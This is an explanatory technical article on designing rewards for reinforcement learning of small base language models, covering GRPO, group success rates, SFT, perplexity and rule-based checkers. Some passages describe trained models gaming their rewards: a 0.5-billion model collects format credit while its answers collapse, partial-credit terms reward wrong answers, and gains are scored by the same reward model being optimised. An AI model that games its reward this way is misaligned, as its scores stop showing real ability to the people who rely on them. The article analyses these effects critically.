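# Building rewards for reinforcement learning on small base models, and reading the gains

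## Small base models, reinforcement learning and the reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a language model on its own output. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This usually happens after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Since early 2025 many groups have applied it to models small enough to train on a single machine, mostly for mathematics and programming. Anyone doing this has to build the reward and then decide whether a higher score means a better model, and both tasks depend on what the model could already do before this training.

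### What a base model does with a prompt

A base model has only been pretrained. It has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, books and code, so it treats a prompt as the opening of a document. Given a maths question, it may write a solution, but it may also write a second question or a list of multiple-choice options, because documents that contain a question often continue that way. People therefore wrap the question in a template, which is fixed text that makes an answer the likely continuation, such as a line introducing a conversation between a user and an assistant.

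Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested how the prompt template affects whether a base model answers a question or just continues the text. They gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and had GPT-4o-mini classify each reply. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template, so Liu and colleagues suspected that these models' pretraining text included questions joined to answers.

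An instruction-tuned model has had further training that makes it answer by default. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two typical stages of this training for Index-1.9B, a model from the video company Bilibili. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict the tokens of example answers. The team filtered more than ten million instruction–response pairs down to fewer than 100,000 for this stage. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The team used over 100,000 such pairs.

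The line between the two kinds of model is less clean than the names suggest. Li and colleagues also trained a twin, Index-1.9B-Pure, on the same recipe with all instruction-like data removed from pretraining. The ordinary base model averaged 64.92 on six general benchmarks and the twin 50.61. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the scores were 28.20 and 12.59. Both are "base" models by the usual definition, and neither had had any SFT. The model card that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, publishes for Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base calls it "pre-trained only" and unsuited to direct interaction, but adds that pretraining covered the control tokens that mark turns in a chat. (The card's overview then lists the training stage as pre-training and post-training, presumably a line carried over from the chat version.)

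Small here means roughly 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar upper limit of "fewer than 8B". Qwen3.5, a current family, has small models of 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters according to VentureBeat, the largest falling just outside the range. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are useful because researchers can start reinforcement learning from different stages of training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists checkpoints for the 1-billion OLMo 2 and the 7-billion OLMo 3, from base through SFT and DPO to the final instruction-tuned model. At the bottom of the range, *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) suggests models such as SmolLM2-135M, Gemma 3 270M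 and Pythia-410M, all small enough to fine-tune in full on one modest cloud GPU.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt is a school maths problem and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a step runs as follows.

1. The trainer draws a prompt from a fixed set.
2. The policy, meaning the model in training seen as a probability distribution over answers, writes G answers to it, with enough randomness that they differ. Each answer is a rollout and the G of them form a group. Ghosh and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8 and 16.
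3. The reward function scores each rollout. Say G is 4 and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
4. The trainer subtracts the group's mean, 0.25, from each score. The correct rollout now stands at +0.75 and the other three at −0.25. These numbers are the advantages (many implementations also rescale them).
5. The optimiser changes the model's weights so that the tokens of the correct rollout become more probable where they occurred, and the tokens of the other three less probable.
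6. A penalty, described below, charges the policy for drifting away from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting policy.

Then the trainer draws new prompts and the updated policy writes new rollouts. SFT also makes tokens more probable, but it takes them from a dataset. In RL the policy writes every token, so an answer it never writes can't be rewarded.

GRPO simplifies an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will get, and computes advantages from its predictions. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's mean instead, which saves much memory. Both methods limit how far one batch can move the policy. They track the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the rollout was generated, and stop rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a band around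 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Ghosh and colleagues note that without the value model, GRPO can be more sensitive to the scale of the rewards, the width of that band, the penalty and the group size.

### What the training maximises

In words, the policy should earn as much reward as possible on average, minus a charge for moving away from the reference model. In symbols:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right) \right]$$

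Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over answers sampled from the policy of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

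How much the penalty matters depends on the reward. Liu and colleagues argue that learned reward models need the penalty because they are accurate only on text similar to their training data, and that a rule checking the final answer doesn't have this weakness. They therefore set $\beta$ to zero, which also saves the memory needed for the reference model. Ghosh and colleagues keep a small penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.003, even when answers can be checked. Their 4-billion-parameter model drifted far from the starting model, and its score on a science and engineering test fell from 48.6% to 46.9%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.01 brought the score to 47.6%, a partial recovery at best and a gain small enough to be noise.

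The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With rewards of 0 and 1, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which at $\beta = 0.01$ is $e^{100}$. The optimal policy therefore puts nearly all its probability on correct answers, even if they were very rare at the start, provided their initial probability was not zero. Small models often fall far short of this optimum, usually because a rare correct answer is unlikely to appear in the handful of rollouts sampled for each prompt.

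### Where rewards come from

Most rewards come from rules, rubrics or learned preference models. A rule is a program that checks an answer, for instance by comparing its last number with a reference, running tests on its code or looking for a required format. A rubric is a list of weighted written criteria, and a judge, usually another language model, scores how well the answer meets each one. A learned preference model is a network trained on many choices between pairs of answers to predict a score for a new answer.

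All three usually give a single number at the end of the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces the credit assignment problem to this, since one number is used to score hundreds of tokens. A rollout with a sound derivation but an unreadable last line scores 0, and the update then lowers the probability of both the derivation and the last line.

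A static reward is the same function for the whole run, while a dynamic reward changes its criteria, weights or thresholds as training goes on. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) place rubric methods on a similar spectrum, from fixed principles to criteria that evolve with the policy. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues for changing rubrics during training because fixed ones become less informative as the policy improves. Shan and Shao list feedback loops and drifting criteria among the risks. Even when the reward function is static, a rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group. The correct rollout above had an advantage of +0.75 because the other three failed, and its advantage would have been zero if all four had succeeded.

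The word "baseline" needs care, because the field uses it for two unrelated things:

- Subtracted baseline: the 0.25 that the trainer took away from each score in the example.
- Comparison run: the untrained 7-billion chat model that scored 25.6% on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, against which Ghosh and colleagues set the 40.3% of its GRPO-trained version.

Ghosh and colleagues use "baseline" in both senses, writing of "intra-group baselines" when describing their method and of a "GRPO baseline" in their results. Their tables also label the starting models "Base", although one is a chat model, one is instruction-tuned and one is distilled from a larger reasoning system. None of these is a base model in the sense used here, so the reported gains are not gains over one.

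### Why size matters to the reward

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) ran a very simple test of what reinforcement learning can teach a model. They trained models to write one particular film quotation, rewarding them only when the whole quotation appeared. The table gives the probability of writing it before and after training. The middle column, added here, gives the probability that a group of eight rollouts would contain at least one success at the start of training.

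| Model | Before | Groups of 8 with a success | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 25% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 2.5% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | about 0% | 0.00% |

Success in training depends on how often the starting policy succeeds, not on parameter count in itself. The largest model, in the last row, failed completely. The same experiment shows the effect of the starting rate within a single model: after Clay and colleagues used SFT to raise Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to 14%, training with the same reward raised it to 98.7%. Size still matters because small models succeed less often at most tasks people would want to train them on. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 83% of the rollouts from Llama-3.2-1B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, earned no reward. When every rollout in a group fails, every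 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

No particular starting success rate guarantees that training will work. On one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began at 3.9%, slightly above the rate that sufficed for the quotation, but the all-or-nothing reward raised it only to 10.2%. Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit for five intermediate results, which a judge model identified, and the rate rose to 92.2%. They had built that reward around a single problem with a known solution, so the result shows that a finer reward can greatly raise the success rate, but gives little evidence of how easily anyone could write one for thousands of problems. A simpler remedy is to choose easier prompts. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained a range of base models directly, found that training fails unless the difficulty of the data matches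 what the model can already explore.

Small base models also fail for reasons that have little to do with the task. They omit the box or tag that the checker looks for, or keep writing after the answer. Some rollouts usually have the right format, so most groups contain both correctly and incorrectly formatted responses, and the policy learns the format quickly. The resulting jump in score makes it look as though the model has learned mathematics.

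Liu and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 33.1% over five maths benchmarks with no template and 7.9% with the template from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. With suitable training questions, reinforcement learning brought it to about 40% from either starting point. The reported gain could therefore be 32 points or 7, depending on whether the template was used. Much of the larger gain is ability that the template had suppressed. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters, which rose from 10.8% to 91.4%. The paper warns that the base model scores low under the template used.

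The amount of repair work needed varies by model family. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), Qwen2.5 base models followed an instruction to box the answer and could begin reinforcement learning immediately, while Llama 3 base models gave inconsistent answers and needed SFT first. The method rewarded consistency and had no reference answers, which probably put Llama at a greater disadvantage than a checker would have. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama-3.2-3B base model directly against a checker, and it improved only slightly.

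A score can jump even when the reward carries no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 44.3% accuracy, with random rewards on prompts of random tokens. When a maths template surrounded the tokens, eight runs ended between 0 and 91.5%, and four gained more than ten points. Without the template, and with a different filter on the tokens, all eight runs ended between 43% and 51%.

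## Measuring the starting policy before choosing a reward

Scoring the model's answers with the planned reward before training takes little compute, and it is a way to find out whether training on that reward can work. The test needs a sample of the training prompts, several answers to each, and the same template, temperature and length limit as the training run. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, sampled 64 answers per question to sort questions by difficulty. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, sampled 16. Aphale and Liu also warn against judging a starting policy by its score at temperature 0, where the model always writes its most probable token. They ran GRPO at temperature 1, and a good score at temperature 0 doesn't show how much the answers at temperature 1 will vary.

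Five measurements from such a sample bear on the choice of reward:

- Success rate on each prompt. Sixteen answers measure it only roughly. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, a sample of 16 will contain no success 44% of the time, and a sample of 64 about 4% of the time.
- Share of answers that the checker can read. If this is low, many of the zeros are format errors.
- Answer length, and the share of answers that hit the limit. Steringa, in *No Supervision, No Problem*, a bachelor's thesis, raised the limit for a 1.5-billion reasoning model from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy on GSM8K problems went from 46.7% to 54.9% with no training at all.
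- Fluency, usually measured as perplexity. This is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.
- Spread of reward within each group.

### The chance of a mixed group

Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout for a given prompt succeeds. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the $G$ rollouts in a group are independent. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. In both cases every advantage is zero. The chance that the group contains both successes and failures is therefore

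$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $G = 8$, about 8% of groups produce an update. With $p = 0.3$ and the same $G$, about 94% do.

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 30% | 75% | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |

Aphale and Liu use the same formula to find the success rate at which half the groups are uninformative, which is 15.9% for groups of 4, 8.3% for 8, 4.2% for 16 and 2.1% for 32. Doubling the group size, and so the sampling compute, only roughly halves the success rate needed for training.

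A mixed group can still give a poor training signal. At $p = 0.01$ and $G = 8$, about 97% of the mixed groups contain exactly one success. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that this makes the update noisy, because the part that pushes towards success comes from a single answer, with no other successes to average it with. Anything else in that answer also becomes more probable.

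The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Because it is concave in $p$, applying it to an average success rate can greatly overstate the share of mixed groups but never understate it. For an average of 30%, the formula gives 94% mixed groups of eight. That is correct if the model solves every prompt 30% of the time, but if it always solves 30% of the prompts and never solves the rest, no group is mixed. Aphale and Liu apply the formula to an average success rate of 18.7% when they estimate that 19% of groups were uninformative for a 3-billion-parameter model. The true share was probably higher, because if the model had solved every problem at that rate, at least one of ten answers would have been correct on 87% of problems, and they measured 70%.

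Rewards that take many values need a different measure, the standard deviation of the reward on each prompt. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt approaches zero as this standard deviation does, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. The result also holds for PPO, despite its value model. In tests on GPT-2 and T5-base, both very old models, they found many such prompts in three of seven text-generation datasets. Raising the learning rate or temperature didn't fix the problem.

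If the reward has several parts, it's worth measuring the spread of each part separately. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and started reinforcement learning from intermediate checkpoints. Format alone could earn 0.1 of the reward. From one early checkpoint, runs with two different random seeds had nearly identical training-reward curves, but one improved a lot on GSM8K and the other barely improved. The weaker run's reward on held-out questions reached only 10%, all of it from format.

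### Changing the prompts, the group size or the method

The measured success rates show which prompts to keep. Aphale and Liu kept programming problems on which a calibration model passed between 1 and 14 of 16 trials, which left about 1,100 problems. That filter is fairly loose, since a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 16 gives a mixed group of eight, with at least one pass and one failure, only 40% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) uses a narrower band, 20% to 80%, chosen so that at least 80% of groups are mixed. At the edges of the band, 83% are. A narrower band discards more data. Success rates change once training starts, so some trainers also filter groups during the run.

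Larger groups help less than the table suggests, because the extra rollouts could have gone to other prompts. At a success rate of 5%, one group of 64 is almost certain to be mixed. The same 64 rollouts in groups of five cover about thirteen prompts and yield nearly three mixed groups on average. Bansal and colleagues compared these two group sizes on 10,000 easy and 10,000 hard questions. Final accuracy was similar, but groups of five reached it with much less computation, especially on the hard questions. Ghosh and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from larger groups. Their 7-billion-parameter chat model reached 40.3% on GSM-Plus with groups of 4 but only 30.8% with groups of 16, while their 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with groups of 16 on most maths benchmarks.

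Partial credit is another option when complete successes are rare but the answers differ in how far they get.

A low starting success rate is not enough reason to give up on reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues started from an early checkpoint that solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, even with eight worked examples in the prompt. In the seeds that worked, training raised this to about 18%. They sampled answers in groups of 32, and if every problem had a 2% success rate, almost half of those groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers.

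Pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves, is a better guide. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards. This is limited evidence, because later checkpoints of the same model are better at most things. If pass@64 is close to zero and no easier prompts exist, there will be very few correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning may also be the wrong choice when good worked solutions are plentiful. Bansal and colleagues found that SFT on about 23 solutions per problem gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning.

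### How much supervised fine-tuning to do first

SFT can supply the first successes. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning hardly converged from a base model that followed the task poorly, because nearly every answer scored very low. After SFT, the model had learned the format and wrote answers worth comparing. A small amount of SFT may be enough. For some of their datasets, Razin and colleagues ran SFT on 1% of the inputs, and reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all the inputs.

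More SFT usually raises the model's score, but it can make the model a worse starting point for RL. Aphale and Liu tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 passes over 5,000 programming problems, then trained each with 400 steps of GRPO, using an all-or-nothing reward and three seeds. Before GRPO, the checkpoint with the most SFT had the best single-answer success rate, 18.7% against 15.1% for the one with the least, but its pass@10 during GRPO peaked at only 48.1%, against 80.6%. They attribute the lower peak to low entropy, meaning that the model put too much probability on its top choices for the next token and wrote nearly identical answers.

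The size of that effect is doubtful. When Aphale and Liu evaluated the final models with 128 answers per problem, the model with the longest SFT still scored lowest, but the scores ranged only from 55.3% to 64.3%. GRPO had also lowered pass@10 for all five checkpoints. Uninformative groups can't be the whole explanation, because they leave a policy roughly unchanged and this one got worse. In one seed, its success rate fell to 8.5% at step 50 and 2.0% at step 200. The same recipe slightly improved every checkpoint of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which started at 35% to 41%.

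Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) support the warning more broadly in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using SFT and then GRPO. In one set of runs on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the final score. With the Qwen3-4B base model, repeated passes over the SFT data raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the final score. Pass@k at large k and the loss on held-out worked solutions were better predictors of the final score.

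The type of SFT also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. *PriFT* (2026) compared three versions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-8B-Base. Ordinary SFT produced a weaker checkpoint than a variant called DFT, but its checkpoint improved substantially with reinforcement learning, more than DFT's did. The paper's own method did best overall after reinforcement learning.

Some models don't need SFT before reinforcement learning. By 10 billion tokens of pretraining, Bansal and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model did as well on GSM8K with direct reinforcement learning as with SFT first, when the SFT data had one solution per problem. SFT first remained better on the harder MATH problems. But SFT lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. It is reasonable to do only enough SFT to get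 readable answers and some successes, and to pick the checkpoint by pass@k at the training temperature.

### A proposed perplexity threshold

Fluency is the one measurement with a published cut-off for very small models. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five base models of 70 to 410 million parameters separately on three corpora: TinyStories (simple children's stories), CNN/DailyMail (news) and Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles). In each of the fifteen runs, they did SFT on 10,000 examples, trained a reward model, then ran 250 steps of PPO.

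Haque and colleagues made synthetic preference pairs. The preferred text was a genuine passage. For the rejected text, they cut the passage off halfway, shuffled its sentences or substituted text from another example. They trained the reward model to score the genuine text higher, then used it to score the models before and after PPO on 200 held-out prompts. The table gives the change in mean reward, with perplexity after SFT in brackets. An asterisk marks a change significant at the 5% level.

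| Model | TinyStories | CNN/DailyMail | Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | −0.075 (51.4) | −0.187 (70.3) | −0.062 (115.1) |
| Pythia-160M | +0.238 (13.5) | −0.198 (29.4) | +0.044 (53.5) |
| Pythia-410M | +1.355* (6.5) | −0.259 (16.2) | −1.043* (25.4) |
| SmolLM2-135M | +0.226 (7.0) | −0.194 (18.8) | +0.015 (24.4) |
| SmolLM2-360M | +0.724* (5.3) | −0.001 (12.7) | +0.272* (16.7) |

Three runs gained significantly and one got significantly worse. Each run has its own reward scale, so the sizes of these changes aren't comparable. Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO works at this scale when perplexity after SFT is below 20 and the reward model can tell good text from bad.

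The perplexity threshold of 20 deserves little weight because it was chosen from these same fifteen runs and wasn't tested on new ones. Eight runs fall below it, and only three of those gained significantly. The corpus separates the results about as well as perplexity does. Four of the five TinyStories runs improved and none of the news runs did, although three of the news runs were below 20. Each cell also has only one run, so the significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between training seeds.

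A more basic problem is that Haque and colleagues built each reward model from the SFT model of the same run. A weak SFT model therefore meant a weak starting policy and probably a weak reward model too, so we can't tell from their results which one limited PPO. Training policies of different fluency against one fixed reward model would separate the two effects.

The gains are also measured with the reward model whose scores PPO was maximising, and Haque and colleagues calculate their win rates from the same scores. They also measured word overlap with the reference text, which fell in all three runs with significant gains. For SmolLM2-360M on Wikitext-103, it fell from 0.206 to 0.141. Overlap is a crude measure for open-ended writing, but these results don't support the claim that the text got better.

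Perplexity is a doubtful predictor for theoretical reasons too. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, can predict later performance poorly, and that the probability a model puts on good answers is what matters. A model can be fluent and still never solve the task. Perplexity per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and the Pythia and SmolLM2 families do this differently. None of the four runs with perplexity above 50 gained significantly, so a very high value is a fair reason to do more SFT first. For perplexities between 10 and 30, success rates and reward spread are probably a better guide.

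### Failures that look like a weak model

Haque and colleagues make a stronger case about the engineering faults they found, which anyone can check for before blaming the model or the reward.

The first involves LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. Some software marks the SFT adapter as non-trainable when passing it to PPO. The run looks normal because the policy keeps generating rollouts and the trainer keeps computing a loss, but the weights never change. A reward change of exactly zero is a sign of this problem, and comparing the adapter's weights before and after one update would reveal it. The fix was to merge the SFT adapter into the model and attach a new one.

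Low numerical precision causes a much more visible failure. PPO computes a probability ratio by subtracting two log-probabilities, which are often nearly equal, and exponentiating the difference. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores few significant digits, this ratio exceeded a million within the first steps for models under 200 million parameters, and the run crashed. Haque and colleagues switched the whole PPO stage to 32-bit numbers.

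The third fault is collapse into incoherent text, which happens when extreme rewards push the policy towards outputs that are very unlikely under the SFT model. The countermeasures were to rescale and clip the rewards, skip batches with an average ratio above 5, and restore the previous weights whenever an invalid number appeared.

Haque and colleagues tested these fixes on Pythia-70M with TinyStories. The standard setup produced no change, and a version with the adapter unfrozen by hand and no reference model failed on the first small batch. Only the run with all the fixes completed all 250 steps, but its reward fell by 0.075, so stable training did not improve the model.

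### The same reward on specialised and general models

Two models of the same size can respond differently to the same reward. Steringa trained four Qwen base models on 240 GSM8K problems, with a reward of 0.4 for using the right tags and another 0.6 for a correct answer inside them. Results are averages over five runs.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 71.8% | 78.7% |
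| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 68.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (general) | 65.3% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (general) | 44.7% | 11.6% |

The maths models gained more, but the test set had only 60 problems. The general 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain amounts to fewer than two problems, and the maths models' gains to four or five. Steringa also gave the untrained models only the question but used a template for the trained ones, and extracted the two groups' answers by different rules, so part of each change may come from the prompt or the scoring.

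The collapse of the 0.5-billion-parameter model is too large for any of that to explain easily. It earned the format reward as reliably as the larger models, but its answers shrank to about 30 tokens, compared with 90 to 100 for the others, and left out the working. Steringa attributes this to limited capacity. The reward is another plausible cause, since it gave 0.4 for tags around a wrong answer. Measuring the model's success rate inside the template before training would have shown how often it could earn the other 0.6.

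Bansal and colleagues ran a cleaner test of specialisation, because they controlled the pretraining. They compared their 1-billion-parameter model with two variants, one trained on an extra 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and the other a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original text. They then applied reinforcement learning directly to all three, using the same kind of problems. The 4-billion model started and finished higher on MATH than the original, but its gain was no larger. The 1-billion model trained on extra mathematics gained substantially more than either.

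## Rewards computed by rules: correctness, format, length and partial credit

Once measurements show that the starting policy sometimes succeeds, the next step is to write a program that detects success. For mathematics and code, this is usually a rule-based reward. The easiest way to build one is to find the answer in the text, then test it, and only then decide whether to score anything else.

```
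def reward(rollout, item):
    answer = extract(rollout)                     # the text after an agreed marker
    if answer is None:
        return 0.0
    if item.tests:
        correct = run_tests(answer, item.tests)   # sandboxed, with a time limit
    else:
        correct = equivalent(answer, item.reference)
    r = 1.0 if correct else 0.0
    r += w_format  * well_formed(rollout)         # optional terms:
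    r += w_partial * progress(answer, item)       # every weight starts at zero
    r -= w_length  * excess_length(rollout)
    return r
```

The reward is binary when the three weights are zero. Each optional term fixes a problem that weak policies have but can also reinforce unwanted behavior.

### Finding the answer and testing it

Extracting answers from small models is harder because they often keep writing after they answer. *Binary Beats Tiered*, a blog post about training Qwen2.5-0.5B, shows the model giving an answer and then repeating the same line with a stray Polish word. The post's extraction code took the first number after the words "The answer is". Taking the last number would fail whenever the model went on to invent a second question.

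Models can also work out the right answer and then write it incorrectly. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model correctly calculated 18 dollars but wrote "1}" as its final answer, which the extractor read as 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, reports that the extraction method alone can change a score on MATH by up to 10 points.

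A maths checker then has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. It can compare cleaned-up text, compare numbers within a tolerance, or test whether two expressions are equal with algebra software. According to Gupta and Joshi, such rules rarely accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of the correct ones. On general science questions they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit, four set-ups of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were provably equal to the reference, depending on the configuration. The audit also found a set-up that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

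Training works less well when the rule rejects correct answers. In one study in the synthesis, the trained model reached 51.8% with an ordinary rule and 54.5% when a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecked the answers that the rule had rejected. The recheck added 6% to the time per step. The study didn't report how often the second model accepted wrong answers, an important omission because the recheck can only turn rejections into acceptances.

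Unit tests usually make the opposite error and accept programs that fail on untested inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. Having a language model write more tests is risky. In one audit, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

The reference answer can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of HumanEval's solutions, so it's worth running the checker on the reference answers before the model's.

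### Format terms

A weak policy often puts a correct answer where the extractor can't find it. The trainer can make the extractor less strict, or reward the policy for using the required format.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compared a lenient reward with a strict one. The lenient reward was 1 for a correct answer in any format and 0 otherwise. The strict one gave −1 to any response without the required format, such as a box around the answer. Under the strict reward, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and the run collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the format from the start, lost accuracy later in training, and its responses became much shorter.

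The size of the penalty probably explains much of this, at least for Llama. A correct answer outside the box scored −1, presumably less than a wrong answer inside it. A small bonus for the right format avoids this problem, so the comparison is evidence against harsh format penalties but provides little evidence about mild ones.

A separate format term may not be needed. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) gave a reward of 1 only for an exact match inside answer tags, which already encourages the model to use the tags. The base model learned the format early in training, but with the chosen prompt it had often used the tags even before training. If a model almost never uses them, the same rule gives nearly all its correct answers a reward of zero.

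If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer. These groups produce no update with a binary reward. Adding a format bonus lets them produce one, but it teaches the model only about format. Some trainers also rescale the rewards within each group, which gives even a tiny bonus full weight in these groups. Once every rollout has the right format, they all earn the same bonus, and it disappears when the trainer subtracts the group's mean. A format bonus therefore affects training early on and should then be harmless, unless the easiest way to earn it makes the answers worse.

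That may be why Qwen2.5-0.5B collapsed in Steringa's runs, which rewarded correct tags. *SimpleRL-Zoo* trained the same model on correctness alone, and its GSM8K score rose from 36.7% to 49.5%. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two experiments differ in data and prompts, but it does make limited capacity a less convincing explanation for the collapse.

Ghosh and colleagues gave a correct answer on GSM8K a reward of 2.0, but several smaller rewards added up to almost as much. A response could earn up to another 1.7 for its tags, its structure, containing a number and having non-empty sections, even if its answer was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter chat model ended with the highest reward, but the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had the highest accuracy. The smaller model rarely wrote well-formed tags in its coding answers, and if the same was true in mathematics, that would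 explain why the most accurate model didn't earn the highest reward.

For code, a program that failed its tests could still earn up to 2.1 of the 3.1 available points. Ghosh and colleagues raised the reward for passing the tests from 1 to 2 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Single-answer success rose by amounts small enough to be noise, from 32.9% to 33.6% on MBPP, from 10.1% to 10.4% on the APPS coding problems, and from 2.8% to 3.2% on Codeforces competition problems.

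### Length terms

Length terms are meant to stop rambling and repetition. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Mistral-7B's responses grew longer during training, but they were gibberish in several languages. This showed up in the share of responses that hit the length limit and in the average length of those that ended on their own. The average length of all responses would not have distinguished the gibberish from more careful reasoning.

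A binary reward already discourages endless responses, because a response that hits the length limit usually has no final answer and scores 0. But a short limit can also cut off responses that were on track to be correct. Ghosh and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, and their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 450 to 500, so many of its responses must have hit the limit, including some that would probably have reached the right answer. Gupta and Joshi describe penalties for cut-off responses as a source of reward noise. An alternative is to leave these responses out of the update, which in one study helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

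A penalty on every token can do more harm. In a group with no correct answer, the shortest wrong answer gets the highest score, so the model learns to write less. A small model may need those tokens to work through the problem. Penalizing length only in correct answers avoids this, as long as a long correct answer still scores higher than any wrong one. Some length penalties also adapt during training.

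### Binary against graded rewards

Partial credit is useful when complete success is so rare that almost every group is uninformative. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an extreme example, though it scored answers with a rubric rather than a rule. Under pass/fail scoring, only 21 of 6,000 answers earned any reward, and an answer that met 92% of the weighted criteria scored the same as an empty one. With six answers per group, at most 21 of 1,000 groups could have produced an update. Graded scoring gave 62.2% of answers a reward above zero. These figures measure usable training signal, not whether the trained model was better.

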